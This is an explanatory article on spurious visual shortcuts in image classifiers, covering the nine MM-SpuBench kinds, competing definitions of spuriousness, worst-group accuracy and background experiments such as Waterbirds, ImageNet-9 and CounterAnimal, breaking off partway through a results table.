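# Spurious visual shortcuts in image classifiers: background, texture, co-occurring objects, scale, colour, orientation, lighting, viewpoint and shape

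## What a visual shortcut is, and the nine kinds

An image classifier is a program that names what a picture shows. A visual shortcut is a rule that lets the program find the right name from something other than the object, such as the grass under a cow. This rule works as long as cows stand on grass. Much of the research on shortcuts is published under other names, such as dataset bias, spurious correlation or simplicity bias. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, treat these as names for largely the same problem.

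The cow is the usual textbook example, and it has been demonstrated with real photographs. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave three pictures of cows to ClarifAI, a commercial image-tagging service, and printed the five highest-confidence tags for each. For a cow in a pasture, the first tag was "cow", at a confidence of 0.99, followed by "pasture" and "grass". For a cow on a beach, the tags were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore", all at 0.97 or higher. These tags were all accurate, but the service left out the cow rather than mistaking it for another animal. A third picture, also by the sea, was tagged "mammal" but not "cow". Three photographs are too few to estimate an error rate, and the paper's measurements come from wildlife cameras.

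### What a classifier learns from labelled images

Nobody writes a description of a cow into a modern classifier. Its developers collect photographs, attach a label such as "cow" or "camel" to each, and run a training procedure that adjusts the millions of numbers inside a neural network until the network's answers agree with the labels. Write $x_i$ for the $i$-th picture and $y_i$ for its label. The procedure then looks for a network $f$ that makes the average penalty over all $n$ training images small:

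$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

The penalty $\ell$ grows as the network's answer moves away from the label. The formula uses only pictures and labels, so no term marks which pixels belong to the cow or penalises using the grass. Ye and colleagues explain that if a cue is closely correlated with the label and easier to learn than the object, a network trained this way will prioritise that cue.

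A core feature is a property of the object that makes the label correct, such as the build of a cow's head and body. A spurious cue, such as the grass, is a visual property that occurs with the label in the training data but does not make the label correct. A shortcut is a decision rule that uses a spurious cue and fails when the cue no longer predicts the label.

Testing often fails to expose such a rule, because developers usually test a network on labelled images that were not used in training but come from the same collection. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) illustrates the problem with a thought experiment in which most of the cows in a collection stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts, so the network learns to label green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of the cows stand on grass and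 95% of the camels on sand. A rule that checks only the colour of the ground then gets 95% of the training images right. If a random fifth of the collection is held back for testing, it contains about the same mixture, so the rule scores about 95% there too. The rule would score zero on a new set of cows photographed on sandy beaches.

Arjovsky and colleagues argue that shuffling the data is a problem because it makes the training and test images alike and discards information about which patterns stay the same from one source to another. Their real example is MNIST, a well-known set of handwritten digits. The original digits came from different writers under different conditions, and MNIST's compilers mixed them so that the training and test sets had a similar blend of writers. Outside the laboratory nobody does this mixing, so the images a classifier is later used on can differ statistically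 from its training images. Researchers call this difference a distribution shift.

Many experiments on shortcuts use ImageNet. The full database sorts more than 14 million pictures under English nouns, but, as *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out, "trained on ImageNet" usually refers to a smaller benchmark from 2012 with 1,000 categories, 118 of them breeds of dog. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the organisers sent each category's name to several image search engines, in English and in translation, and paid online workers to vote on whether each picture contained the object. The 2012 version has 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images for checking a model during development, and 100,000 test images, with one label per image.

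The organisers found only five labelling errors when they checked 1,500 test images by hand. But the workers judged only whether the object was there, so a category in which every picture showed the object in the same setting would still pass their check. The validation and test images came through the same kind of search and vote as the training images, so high accuracy on them is open to the same doubt as the 95% above. In the average category the object fills 35.8% of the picture, which leaves plenty of room for other cues. In 2011 the organisers added a task in which a program must also draw a box around the object, to test whether it had learned the look of the object "rather than its image context".

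Newer models still have this problem. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) erased the object from ImageNet pictures and filled the hole with plausible scenery. Six representative models predicted the missing object's category in 13.3% of cases on average, compared with the 0.1% expected from random guessing among 1,000 categories.

### The kinds of network

A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small filters across the whole image. A filter in the first layer responds to something like an edge or a spot of colour in a few neighbouring pixels. Each later layer combines the responses of the layer before it, so deeper units cover larger parts of the image. Because the same filter runs everywhere, a CNN responds to a pattern in much the same way wherever it appears in the frame. Shortcut experiments often use ResNet-50, a CNN with fifty layers.

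Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced the vision transformer (ViT) in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). A ViT cuts the image into square patches, often 16 pixels on a side, which makes 196 patches for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. It turns each patch into a list of numbers, adds a code for the patch's position, and then exchanges information between all the patches in each layer. A CNN has a built-in preference for neighbouring pixels, whereas a ViT has to learn from data how the patches are positioned relative to each other. When trained on ImageNet alone, without strong safeguards against memorising it, the paper's ViTs scored a few percentage points below CNNs of similar size. With 14 to 300 million training images, they matched or beat the CNNs. The assumptions built into a network's design are called its inductive bias, and they affect which cues the network picks up.

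CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from internet images paired with captions rather than from a fixed list of categories. One network encodes the image and another encodes the text, and training pulls the codes of matching pairs together. To use CLIP as a classifier, one writes a short caption for each class, such as "a photo of a cow", and picks the caption whose code is closest to the image's. Vision-language models are language models that also take images as input and answer questions about them. Many use an image encoder like CLIP's, so a bias in the encoder can carry over into their answers.

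### Shortcut learning

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) attribute the cow example and a range of other failures to shortcuts, which they define as decision rules that do well on the usual benchmarks but break down under more demanding conditions. In one case, a network detected pneumonia in X-rays from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

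Geirhos and colleagues' clearest demonstration is a toy example. They trained a small network, in which every unit of the first layer connects to every pixel, to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes were in other places. It had learned the shapes' positions instead of their appearance. They add that a CNN's design would prevent it from taking this particular shortcut.

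They use the toy to sort decision rules by how much each one survives:

- Some rules fail even on the training images. "Call it a star if there is a white pixel" is useless, since moons have white pixels as well.
- Some rules fit the training images but fail on new images from the same source. This is overfitting, of which plain memorising is the extreme case.
- Some rules also pass on new images from the same source, and here there are at least three of them. The network could go by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, because the moons are smaller than the stars.
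- The intended rule, shape, still works when the objects change place or size.

Location and pixel count are the shortcuts. A test on images from the same source as the training images cannot distinguish them from shape, however many images it includes. A classifier that counts pixels would fail on a test set with objects of random size, and the network, which learned location, fails on one with objects in random positions. Test images from the same source are called "i.i.d." (independent and identically distributed), and images from a changed source are called "out-of-distribution".

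In this scheme, whether a rule counts as a shortcut depends on which solution people intended. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is subjective, and that nothing in the training images indicated that the network should prefer shape over location. The network's rule fits the data as well as ours does, and we call it a shortcut because we know what we wanted the classifier to do.

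A shortcut forms when a cue often appears with a class in the training data, as grassland does with grazing animals, and the network bases its decision on that cue while neglecting others. This can happen even when the cue belongs to the object. Standard networks label a picture with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant as an elephant. Fur is a real property of cats, but a rule that uses only surface texture ignores most of what makes something a cat. Larger datasets do not reliably prevent shortcuts, according to Geirhos and colleagues, because a systematic bias can remain as a dataset grows. Networks that use shortcuts do generalise, but in unintended ways. One described a green hillside with no animals on it as a herd of grazing sheep.

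### The nine kinds

Any visual property that correlates with a label can become a shortcut, so every list of kinds is partly a matter of convenience. The nine kinds used here follow MM-SpuBench, a test for vision-language models that Wenqian Ye and co-authors published in June 2024 and have since revised. The table gives the test's original names beside plainer ones. The examples are illustrations, not measured results.

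| Kind | Name in MM-SpuBench | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | Background | The scenery around the object decides the label. | A classifier misses a cow because it stands on a beach. |
| Texture | Texture and Noise | Surface pattern or image grain decides the label. | A cat's outline with elephant skin gets the label "elephant". |
| Co-occurring objects | Co-occurring Objects | A second object that often accompanies the class stands in for it. | A keyboard on a desk brings up the label "computer mouse" when there is no mouse. |
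| Scale | Relative Size | The object's size, in the frame or beside other things, is unusual for its class. | A distant car gets the label "toy car". |
| Colour | Colorization | A colour typical of some class decides the label. | A green tomato gets the label "lime". |
| Orientation | Orientation | The object lies or hangs in a position unusual for its class. | A classifier fails on a chair that has fallen on its side. |
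| Lighting | Lighting and Shadows | Light or shadow changes how the object looks. | A dog at dusk shows only as a dark patch. |
| Viewpoint | Perspective and Angle | The camera sees the object from an uncommon direction. | A bicycle seen from directly above shrinks to a thin line. |
| Shape | Shape | An outline typical of some class decides the label. | A round wall clock gets the label "plate". |

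"Scale" replaces "Relative Size" because an object can be small in the frame without being small next to its neighbours, and both matter. "Viewpoint" replaces "Perspective and Angle" to separate the camera's position from the object's, which "orientation" covers.

The MM-SpuBench paper describes the nine kinds as coarse and allows a single image to fall under two of them. Starting from the mistakes of one vision-language model, GPT-4o, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) identified 124 types of spurious correlation in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*. Some cues fit none of the nine kinds. Examples are position in the frame, which the star-and-moon network used, and the barely visible traces that JPEG compression leaves in an image file, which are the main subject of *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026).

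The definitions in both MM-SpuBench and the table also differ in what they describe. For background, texture, co-occurring objects, colour and shape, something in the picture suggests a class, and the classifier wrongly predicts that class. For orientation, lighting and viewpoint, the object appears in conditions that are rare in photographs of its class, and the definitions do not mention another class that those conditions suggest. A chair on its side, for example, may be hard to recognise, but its position does not suggest another piece of furniture. Scale can fit either description. A distant car may cover too few pixels to be recognised, or the classifier may treat its small size as evidence for "toy car".

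## When a cue counts as spurious

Calling a cue spurious means judging that it should not decide the label, and researchers make that judgement on different grounds. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026) records the reasons given in 287 papers for calling a correlation spurious. The most common reason, given in 126 papers, was that the correlation fails on new data. Other reasons were that it was irrelevant to the task (104 papers), that it did harm (80) and that a person would not use it (53). Some papers gave several of these reasons. Only 12 used a causal definition, although "spurious" is a causal term in statistics.

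The choice of criterion hardly affects whether the grass under a cow counts as spurious, but it does affect whether a zebra's stripes or the desert behind a camel count.

### Failure on other data

Statisticians call a correlation spurious if it comes from chance or from a third factor that affects both variables. In Bell and Wang's example, the phase of the moon affects both the tides and the brightness of the night. Changing the tides would not change the brightness, so the correlation between them is spurious. It is also stable, and someone could predict the tides fairly well from how bright the night is.

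In machine learning, a cue is usually called spurious if it correlates with the label in the training data but not in the data the classifier meets later. As Bell and Wang point out, no correlation survives every possible change of data, so this definition means nothing until someone specifies the data the classifier has to handle, which few papers do. For example, a desert background is a good sign of a camel in photographs from the Sahara but a poor one in photographs from zoos.

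*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two origins of such correlations. Some exist in the world, such as waterbirds spending more time on water than landbirds do. Others come from the way people collected the data, as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature. Better sampling would remove the correlation with the signature, but waterbirds would still appear more often on water, and camels more often in the desert.

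The survey by Ye and colleagues formally defines a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label and occurs with more than one class. Steinmann and colleagues object that this leaves out the most extreme case. If every cow in a collection stood on grass and every camel on sand, the ground would predict the label perfectly but would still be the wrong thing to use. They instead call a correlation spurious if it links the label to a feature that is irrelevant to solving the task in the intended way. If the task were to sort birds by habitat, the background would be relevant and the bird's body would not. This definition covers the extreme case, but someone still has to decide which features are relevant.

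### Changing the cue

The causal definition replaces that decision with a thought experiment. A cue is spurious if changing it, and nothing else, would leave the true label the same. A cow moved to a beach is still a cow, so the ground is spurious however strong the correlation, as is the camel's desert. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) turns this definition into a requirement that a classifier's predictions stay the same when someone alters an irrelevant part of the input.

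Zebra stripes are a harder case. A zebra painted brown is still a zebra, so by the same test its stripes would be spurious too. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023) models the label as a cause of what appears in the image. On that model, being a zebra causes the stripes, and changing an effect does not change its cause, so almost any visible property would count as spurious. One alternative is to ask what label a careful person would give the altered picture. Many people would call a zebra without stripes a horse, so by this test the stripes are not spurious.

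*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) splits the thought experiment into two probabilities. The paper is about text, but the idea also applies to images.

- The probability of necessity covers examples that have both the feature and the label. It is the chance that the label would change if the feature did.
- The probability of sufficiency covers examples that have neither. It is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label.

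The name "Titanic" in a film review has a low probability of both necessity and sufficiency, since swapping in another title doesn't change the reviewer's opinion. The word "not" is often necessary for working out what a sentence implies, but never sufficient without the words around it. Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as one minus its probability of sufficiency, and they admit that this definition, taken strictly, makes nearly every feature spurious.

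Stripes in an image, like the word "not" in a text, can matter to the correct label without being enough to determine it. Stripes are needed to distinguish a zebra from a horse, but a striped sofa is not a zebra. It seems best to call stripes on a horse-like body a core feature, and a striped pattern on any object a spurious cue.

### On the object or off it

*Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) uses a simpler definition: core features are always part of the object's definition, while spurious features tend to occur with the object without being part of it, like the fingers in pictures of sticking plasters. For each of 232 ImageNet classes, Singla and Feizi took the five units near the output of a network that contributed most to the prediction. Online workers looked at the images that activated each unit most, with the important region highlighted, and chose between "main object",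 "separate objects" and "background". By majority vote, 160 of the 1,160 units were spurious, and 93 classes had at least one.

This is attractive mainly because it is easy to apply. But the workers' question does not quite match the written definition. For example, a worker would call the yellow of a banana core because it is on the main object, even though yellow is not *always* part of a banana, since unripe bananas are green. Singla and Feizi also warn that their method may miss cues with no particular location in the image.

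Two examples from MM-SpuBench are harder to classify under this definition. In one, a model mistakes a toy car for a real car because the camera was close. The car's own pixels may look the same either way, so the best evidence that it is a toy is the hand or table leg next to it. This definition would count that evidence as spurious because it lies outside the object. In the other, a model labels any scene with a microwave as a kitchen. A kitchen is a scene and has no outline, so the microwave can't be classed as inside or outside it. The room would still be a kitchen without the microwave, but it might not be if the stove, sink and cupboards were also gone. The model's mistake is to treat the microwave, which is weak evidence for a kitchen, as proof.

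Bell and Wang add that what counts as the object often depends on the list of labels. They reproduce an ImageNet picture labelled "tench", a kind of fish, in which a person poses with the catch. Only the fish is relevant, because ImageNet's thousand categories include "tench" but neither "angler" nor "person".

### Harm in use

*Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) defines spurious features by how the classifier uses them. A feature is correlated with a class if it often appears with the class but also appears without it. It becomes spurious once the classifier uses it as evidence for the class, and harmful if it is enough to trigger the class when no such object is in the picture. For example, a bird feeder is harmful if the classifier labels a picture of an empty feeder "hummingbird". Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) adopt the same criterion in *Spawrious*,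 a set of test images of dogs, and note that spurious features are not always harmful, since people use context too.

Anyone with the right pictures can check whether a cue meets this definition, but the definition misses one kind of failure. For example, a classifier that outputs "cow" only when it detects both a cow and grass would not mislabel an empty meadow. Grass would therefore not count as spurious, even though the classifier would miss every cow on a beach.

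"Harm" also has a social meaning in this literature. Bell and Wang's examples include an Amazon recruiting tool that marked down women's résumés because most of the résumés it had learned from were men's. A cue can be harmful in this sense even when it predicts well.

### A worked example

In a training collection with the same invented proportions as before, 95 of 100 cows are on grass and 5 on sand, while 95 of 100 camels are on sand and 5 on grass. The rule that uses only the ground is again 95% accurate. Its accuracy falls to 50% on a balanced collection, with half of each animal on each surface, and to 5% on a reversed one, with 95 cows on sand and 95 camels on grass.

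The rule is the same in all three cases, and only the mixture has changed. To describe the rule itself, researchers divide the pictures into groups, one for each combination of class $c$ and cue $z$, and report the lowest accuracy among them:

$$\text{worst-group accuracy}=\min_{(c,\,z)}\;P(\text{prediction}=c\mid \text{class } c,\ \text{cue } z)$$

The background rule correctly classifies all cows on grass and all camels on sand, but no cows on sand or camels on grass. Its worst-group accuracy is therefore 0%. The table compares it with two other hypothetical classifiers.

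| Classifier | Training mix | Balanced mix | Reversed mix | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the ground | 95% | 50% | 5% | 0% |
| Uses only the animal, and is right 90% of the time on any ground | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Uses both: always right on the usual ground, right 60% of the time on the unusual one | 98% | 80% | 62% | 60% |

On the training mix, the classifier that ignores the ground has the lowest accuracy. Accuracy on any mixture is an average of the four group accuracies, weighted by group size, so it cannot fall below the accuracy of the worst group. Preparing for the least favourable mixture therefore means improving the worst group, as Yang, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Change is Hard* (2023).

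Worst-group accuracy is hard to measure well because someone has to record the cue in every picture, and the groups that matter most are small. If a test set has only five pictures of cows on sand, one picture changes that group's accuracy by 20 percentage points. Yang and colleagues, who trained more than 10,000 models, also found that improving worst-group accuracy can lower worst-case precision, meaning that a larger share of the predictions of some class are wrong.

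### The formula and its limits

Yang and colleagues also propose a formula for spurious correlations, which MM-SpuBench adopts:

$$p(z\mid c,\text{core})\gg p(z\mid \text{core})$$

Here $z$ is the cue, $c$ the class, and "core" stands for the object's core features. The left side is how often the cue appears given those features and the class, and the right side is how often it appears given the features alone. The formula comes from Bayes' theorem, which in a shortened form gives:

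$$p(c\mid \text{core},z)=p(c\mid \text{core})\times\frac{p(z\mid c,\text{core})}{p(z\mid \text{core})}$$

The fraction is the factor by which the cue should raise one's belief in the class.

When the core features determine the class, as they do for a cow in plain view, the label adds no information. In the invented collection, 95% of animals with a cow's build stand on grass, and this is still 95% once we know the label is "cow", so the fraction is exactly 1. The label does add information when an animal is so far away that its build fits a cow and a camel equally well. Half of such animals are cows, so the chance of grass is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.5. For the cows alone it is 0.95, so the fraction is 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9, and seeing grass raises the probability of "cow" from 50% to 95%.

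The fraction is at most $1/p(c\mid\text{core})$, because a probability cannot exceed 1. If the core features already make "cow" 90% likely, the limit is about 1.11, which is not "much greater than" 1. So the formula can hold only when the core features leave the class uncertain.

That is a problem, because in many standard tests the core features fully determine the label. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) describes perfectly informative core features, together with an imperfect cue, as one of the most canonical cases. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, give two examples: Waterbirds, where the bird's body determines the label, and CelebA, where the task is to name the hair colour in photographs of celebrities. Yang and colleagues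 list both datasets as containing spurious correlations, although neither does by their own formula. Comparing $p(z\mid c)$ with $p(z)$ instead describes these datasets better; for cows and grass, the values are 95% and 50%. Another fix would be to define "core" as what the network has extracted so far, which may be very little early in training.

Someone must also decide which features are core before applying the formula. If "core" covered only the cow's head, the udder would satisfy the inequality and count as spurious.

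A model can rely on a spurious cue even when another feature predicts the label perfectly. Puli and colleagues trained a linear model on 1,000 examples of 300 numbers each. One number was the correct label, another was a cue that was ten times larger in scale and agreed with the label in 90% of the examples, and the other 298 were noise. The model reached 100% accuracy on the training examples but scored below 40% on new ones where the cue agreed with the label only 10% of the time. It had relied on the cue for most of the training examples and fitted the rest by memorising their noise.

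### Shortcuts and invariance failures

In the invented collection, sand is rare for cows and common for camels. Suppose that 5 of the cows and 5 of the camels appear at night. Night pictures are as rare as cows on sand, but a dark picture is equally likely to show either animal, so darkness does not predict the class. A classifier that does badly at night has an invariance failure, meaning that it loses accuracy because a condition was rare in training, whereas one that answers "camel" whenever it detects sand uses a shortcut.

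*Change is Hard* calls the night problem attribute imbalance. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2021) calls it low-data drift, and treats a condition missing entirely from training as its extreme case. With a spurious correlation, the link between the attribute and the label changes between training and test, whereas with low-data drift only the attribute's frequency changes. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) illustrates spurious correlation with a training set of red squares, yellow ellipses and blue hearts, where colour identifies the shape. If the shapes were usually red and occasionally blue, in the same proportions for each shape, colour would carry no information about shape, though a network might still struggle with the blue ones.

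The same dataset can have both problems, and worst-group accuracy does not distinguish them. A model could score 40% on both cows at night and cows on sand, for different reasons. MM-SpuBench's example for colour, a model that fails to recognise green or brown bananas, is also ambiguous. The model may have seen few green bananas, which would be an invariance failure, or it may have learned that long green things are cucumbers, which would be reliance on a spurious cue.

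### Swapping, removing and showing the cue alone

The best way to test whether a classifier relies on a cue is to swap it for one typical of another class. If it does, its errors should shift towards that class. Lynch and colleagues did this with computer-generated pictures of four dog breeds. In one of their hardest versions, most of the dachshunds in the training set were on mountains and most of the labradors were in snow. The test pictures showed each breed in another breed's usual setting. A ResNet-50 with ordinary training scored 98–99% on familiar combinations and 71% on the new ones. The networks tended to mistake bulldogs on mountains for dachshunds, and dachshunds in snow for labradors.

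With only two classes, comparing how accuracy changes for each class can help identify a shortcut. If a classifier uses the background to tell cows from camels, moving both animals onto sand should raise its accuracy on camels and lower it on cows, whereas moving both into darkness should lower its accuracy on both. The direction of the errors doesn't help here, because a misclassified cow can only be labelled a camel.

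Swapping a cue can also change other features of the input. Joshi and colleagues tested a language model on two sets of sentence pairs that shared most of their words. In both sets, the model had to recognise that one sentence did not follow from the other. It got 56.2% right on the first set and 93.6% on the second. The first set also contained grammar that was rare in training, so the low score did not measure reliance on shared words alone.

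Removing the cue is less informative. Hiding the sand under a cow may improve accuracy, but so may brightening a night picture, so an improvement does not show whether the cue was misleading or the picture was just difficult. Removing a cue can also make a picture harder to classify. Singla and Feizi added noise to parts of ImageNet pictures and found that, for the class "drake", disturbing any spurious feature lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy by more than 40%, while disturbing any core feature lowered it by less than 5%. That is good evidence that the network needed the surroundings to recognise the drake, but it does not show that the network would answer "drake" from the surroundings alone. Neuhaus and colleagues also object to masking because cutting out an object exactly leaves its outline behind, and covering it with a box can hide much of the scene.

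A small loss of accuracy after a cue is removed doesn't prove that the network ignores the cue, either. *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues* (2023) found that networks learned the robust features but still used spurious ones whenever the test images contained them. Such a network could do well when the cue is removed but badly when it is swapped for a different one.

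Showing the cue alone tests the harm criterion directly. If a picture of empty sand gets the label "camel", the sand is serving as evidence for a class, which darkness would not do. Neuhaus and colleagues searched 9 million photographs for such pictures and kept 75 for each of 100 cues, after two people confirmed that the object was missing. They then measured how well a network's confidence separated these pictures from ones that did show the class, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The ResNet-50 they used to find the cues scored 0.63. A vision transformer trained on the usual thousand categories scored 0.85, and one first trained on a much larger version of ImageNet scored 0.92.

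These scores do not show how often classifiers label an empty feeder "hummingbird", because the collection includes only pictures that at least two of four reference networks had already misclassified. The thousand categories also do not include "bird feeder", so "hummingbird" may be the nearest available label. But the networks also labelled some pictures of bees on a feeder "hummingbird", even though "bee" is one of the categories.

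### When context is evidence

Some would say that classifiers should use context, as people do. If a distant shape could be a cow or a camel and it stands on sand, "camel" is right 95% of the time at the rates in the invented collection. A classifier that ignored the sand would lose useful information. For the toy car, context may be the only information available.

One reply is that the value of sand as evidence depends on where the classifier is used. In the balanced collection, sand gives no information about the label, and in the reversed one, answering "camel" because of sand is wrong 95% of the time. The classifier cannot determine from the pictures which situation it is in, so somebody has to decide whether the training rates will hold.

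The other reply concerns how much weight context should get. Suppose an animal's build favours "cow" by 9 to 1, and the sand it stands on favours "camel" by 19 to 1. If build and ground are independent within each class, the combined odds are 19 to 9 for "camel", or about 68%. "Camel" is then a reasonable guess at the training rates, but a bad one in a zoo, where the link between sand and camels may not hold. If the animal is in plain view and its build favours "cow" by 999 to 1, the probability of "cow" is about 98% despite the sand. A classifier that weighed the evidence correctly would therefore rarely choose the class favoured by the ground over the one favoured by a clear view of the animal. In the bee example, the classifier followed the feeder even though the bees were visible.

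## Background scenery

The background of a picture is everything except the labelled object. For a cow in a field, this is the grass, the fence and the sky.

The boundary between an object and its background is not always obvious. A cow's shadow falls outside the cow's outline, but the shadow's shape may reveal which animal cast it. A duck's reflection has the duck's form and colours. If an experimenter leaves either in the picture, a network may recognise the animal from what is supposed to be background. The branch under a bird also counts as background because it lies outside the bird's outline, although it is an object in its own right.

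Some ImageNet classes are places, like the kitchen discussed earlier. In a picture labelled "seashore", the sand and water are core features. These classes also make experiments harder to score. When Bersch and colleagues erased the objects from ImageNet pictures, networks sometimes classified a coastal scene as "seashore" or a mountain scene as "valley". Those answers count as errors, although they correctly describe what is left in the picture.

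### The same animals in new places

Beery and colleagues used wildlife pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by movement or heat. The scenery at each camera hardly changes, and no photographer chooses the framing. Each location also had its own mix of species, so the scenery gave some indication of which animal was in the picture.

The experiment used 57,868 pictures from 20 locations in the American Southwest, with 15 classes of animal. Beery and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained CNN on 13,553 pictures from ten of the locations. They then tested it on pictures taken at the same ten locations on other days, and on pictures from nine new locations. They repeated the experiment with pictures cropped to a box around the animal.

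| Input | Error at familiar locations | Error at new locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

Cropping removes most of the scenery, and it reduced the gap between familiar and new locations from 22 percentage points to about 11. But the error rate on crops still more than doubled at new locations. Some background remains inside the boxes, and a new location can also bring a different camera, light and angles. The network labelled one bobcat in an unfamiliar pose "raccoon". *WildIng* (2026), which uses these pictures to test transfer between regions, lists poor light, motion blur, vegetation in front of the animal and extreme close-ups among the difficulties in them. The experiment therefore measures the effect of moving to a new location, of which scenery accounts for an unknown part.

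Collecting more pictures at the training locations barely helped. Accuracy on crops from new locations was 80.6% with a quarter of the training pictures from each location, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them.

### Pasting objects onto other scenery

An experimenter can isolate the effect of the background by keeping the object's pixels and changing everything else. Shiori Sagawa and co-authors did this in 2020 with Waterbirds, a dataset of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto pictures of water or land. The classifier labels each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In the training set, most waterbirds are on water and most landbirds are on land. The test set has all four combinations of bird type and background.

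Researchers also use Waterbirds to test models that learned from other pictures. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports these accuracies for OpenAI's CLIP:

| | On water | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| Landbirds | 90.5% | 99.1% |

CLIP scores 18.2 points lower on waterbirds when the background changes from water to land, but 8.6 points higher on landbirds. As in the earlier example of cows and camels on sand, these opposite changes suggest that CLIP treats land as evidence for "landbird", an association it presumably learned from captioned pictures on the internet.

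*Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to nine broad classes, including dogs, birds, vehicles, insects and fish. Its dataset, ImageNet-9, has several versions of each test picture. One version places the object on a background from another picture of the same class, and another uses a background from a picture of a randomly chosen class. Both have rough edges from the pasting, so the difference in accuracy between them measures the effect of the background's class more cleanly than a comparison with the original photographs would.

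A ResNet-50 that Xiao and colleagues trained on the nine classes scored 96.3% on the original pictures, 89.9% with same-class backgrounds and 75.6% with random ones. Pasting alone therefore lowered accuracy by about 6 points, and the wrong kind of background lowered it by another 14. This gap between same-class and random backgrounds was 13 to 22 points across all the networks trained on the nine classes, but only 6 to 14 for networks trained on the full thousand categories. Xiao and colleagues suspected that the finer categories or the larger number of pictures might explain the difference, but when they varied each separately, the gap hardly changed.

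They also trained networks on backgrounds alone. These networks scored about 40–50% on ordinary pictures, where guessing would get 11%, so the scenery in ImageNet contains a lot of information about the class. But some of that score may come from the object, because the size of the patched-over area in the background-only pictures can hint at what was removed. A network trained only on cut-out objects, with no scenery, still scored about 23% on these pictures.

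The paper's most quoted result is that Xiao and colleagues could find, for 87.5% of the cut-out objects, at least one background that made the network answer with the background's class. This was a worst-case search, so it gives little indication of how often a network fails on ordinary photographs, but it does show that a background can shift answers toward its own class. The most effective insect background led a ResNet-50 to answer "insect" for 52% of the objects that were not insects.

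Training on random backgrounds removed most of this dependence. It raised accuracy on randomly mixed test pictures by 17.3 points but somewhat lowered accuracy on the originals. More accurate networks tended to lose less accuracy when the background changed, even though they were better at guessing the class from the background alone.

A suppression test in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) added noise to a background region in pictures of loggerhead turtles, instead of cutting and pasting. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 96.9% to 23.1%, and a CLIP model's fell from 84.6% to 30.8%. A vision transformer trained as an ordinary classifier started lower, at 76.9%, and fell to 46.2%. The test used pictures in which the background cue was already known to be strong, so these losses are not typical of ImageNet as a whole. Scenery usually covers more of a picture than the object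 does, and *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) suggests that this may make scenery easier for a network to use.

### CounterAnimal and the dispute over CLIP

CLIP models did much better than earlier networks on several altered versions of ImageNet, and some researchers took this as a sign that they had largely avoided ImageNet's shortcuts. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* that those tests targeted the shortcuts of networks trained on ImageNet, and that a model trained on internet pictures might use different ones. They built a test called CounterAnimal to look for them.

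The researchers downloaded recent animal photographs from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings, and labelled each background by hand, using labels such as snow, grass, water and sky. They then ran one CLIP model on the photographs and kept the animals for which its accuracy varied by more than 5 percentage points between backgrounds. For each of these animals, they put the photographs with the background that gave the highest accuracy into an "easy" group and those with the background that gave the lowest into a "hard" group. The resulting dataset has 13,100 photographs of 45 kinds of animal.

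This CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass. It recognised 87.8% of vultures against the sky and 41.8% in trees. It also recognised 56.9% of dung beetles on earth and 17.0% on a person's hand, which counts as a background here.

| Model | Easy | Hard | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, used to choose the photographs | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, OpenAI's data | 73.1% | 56.6% | 16.5 |
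| CLIP ViT-B/16, heavily filtered data | 85.0% | 70.6% | 14.4 |
| ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 |

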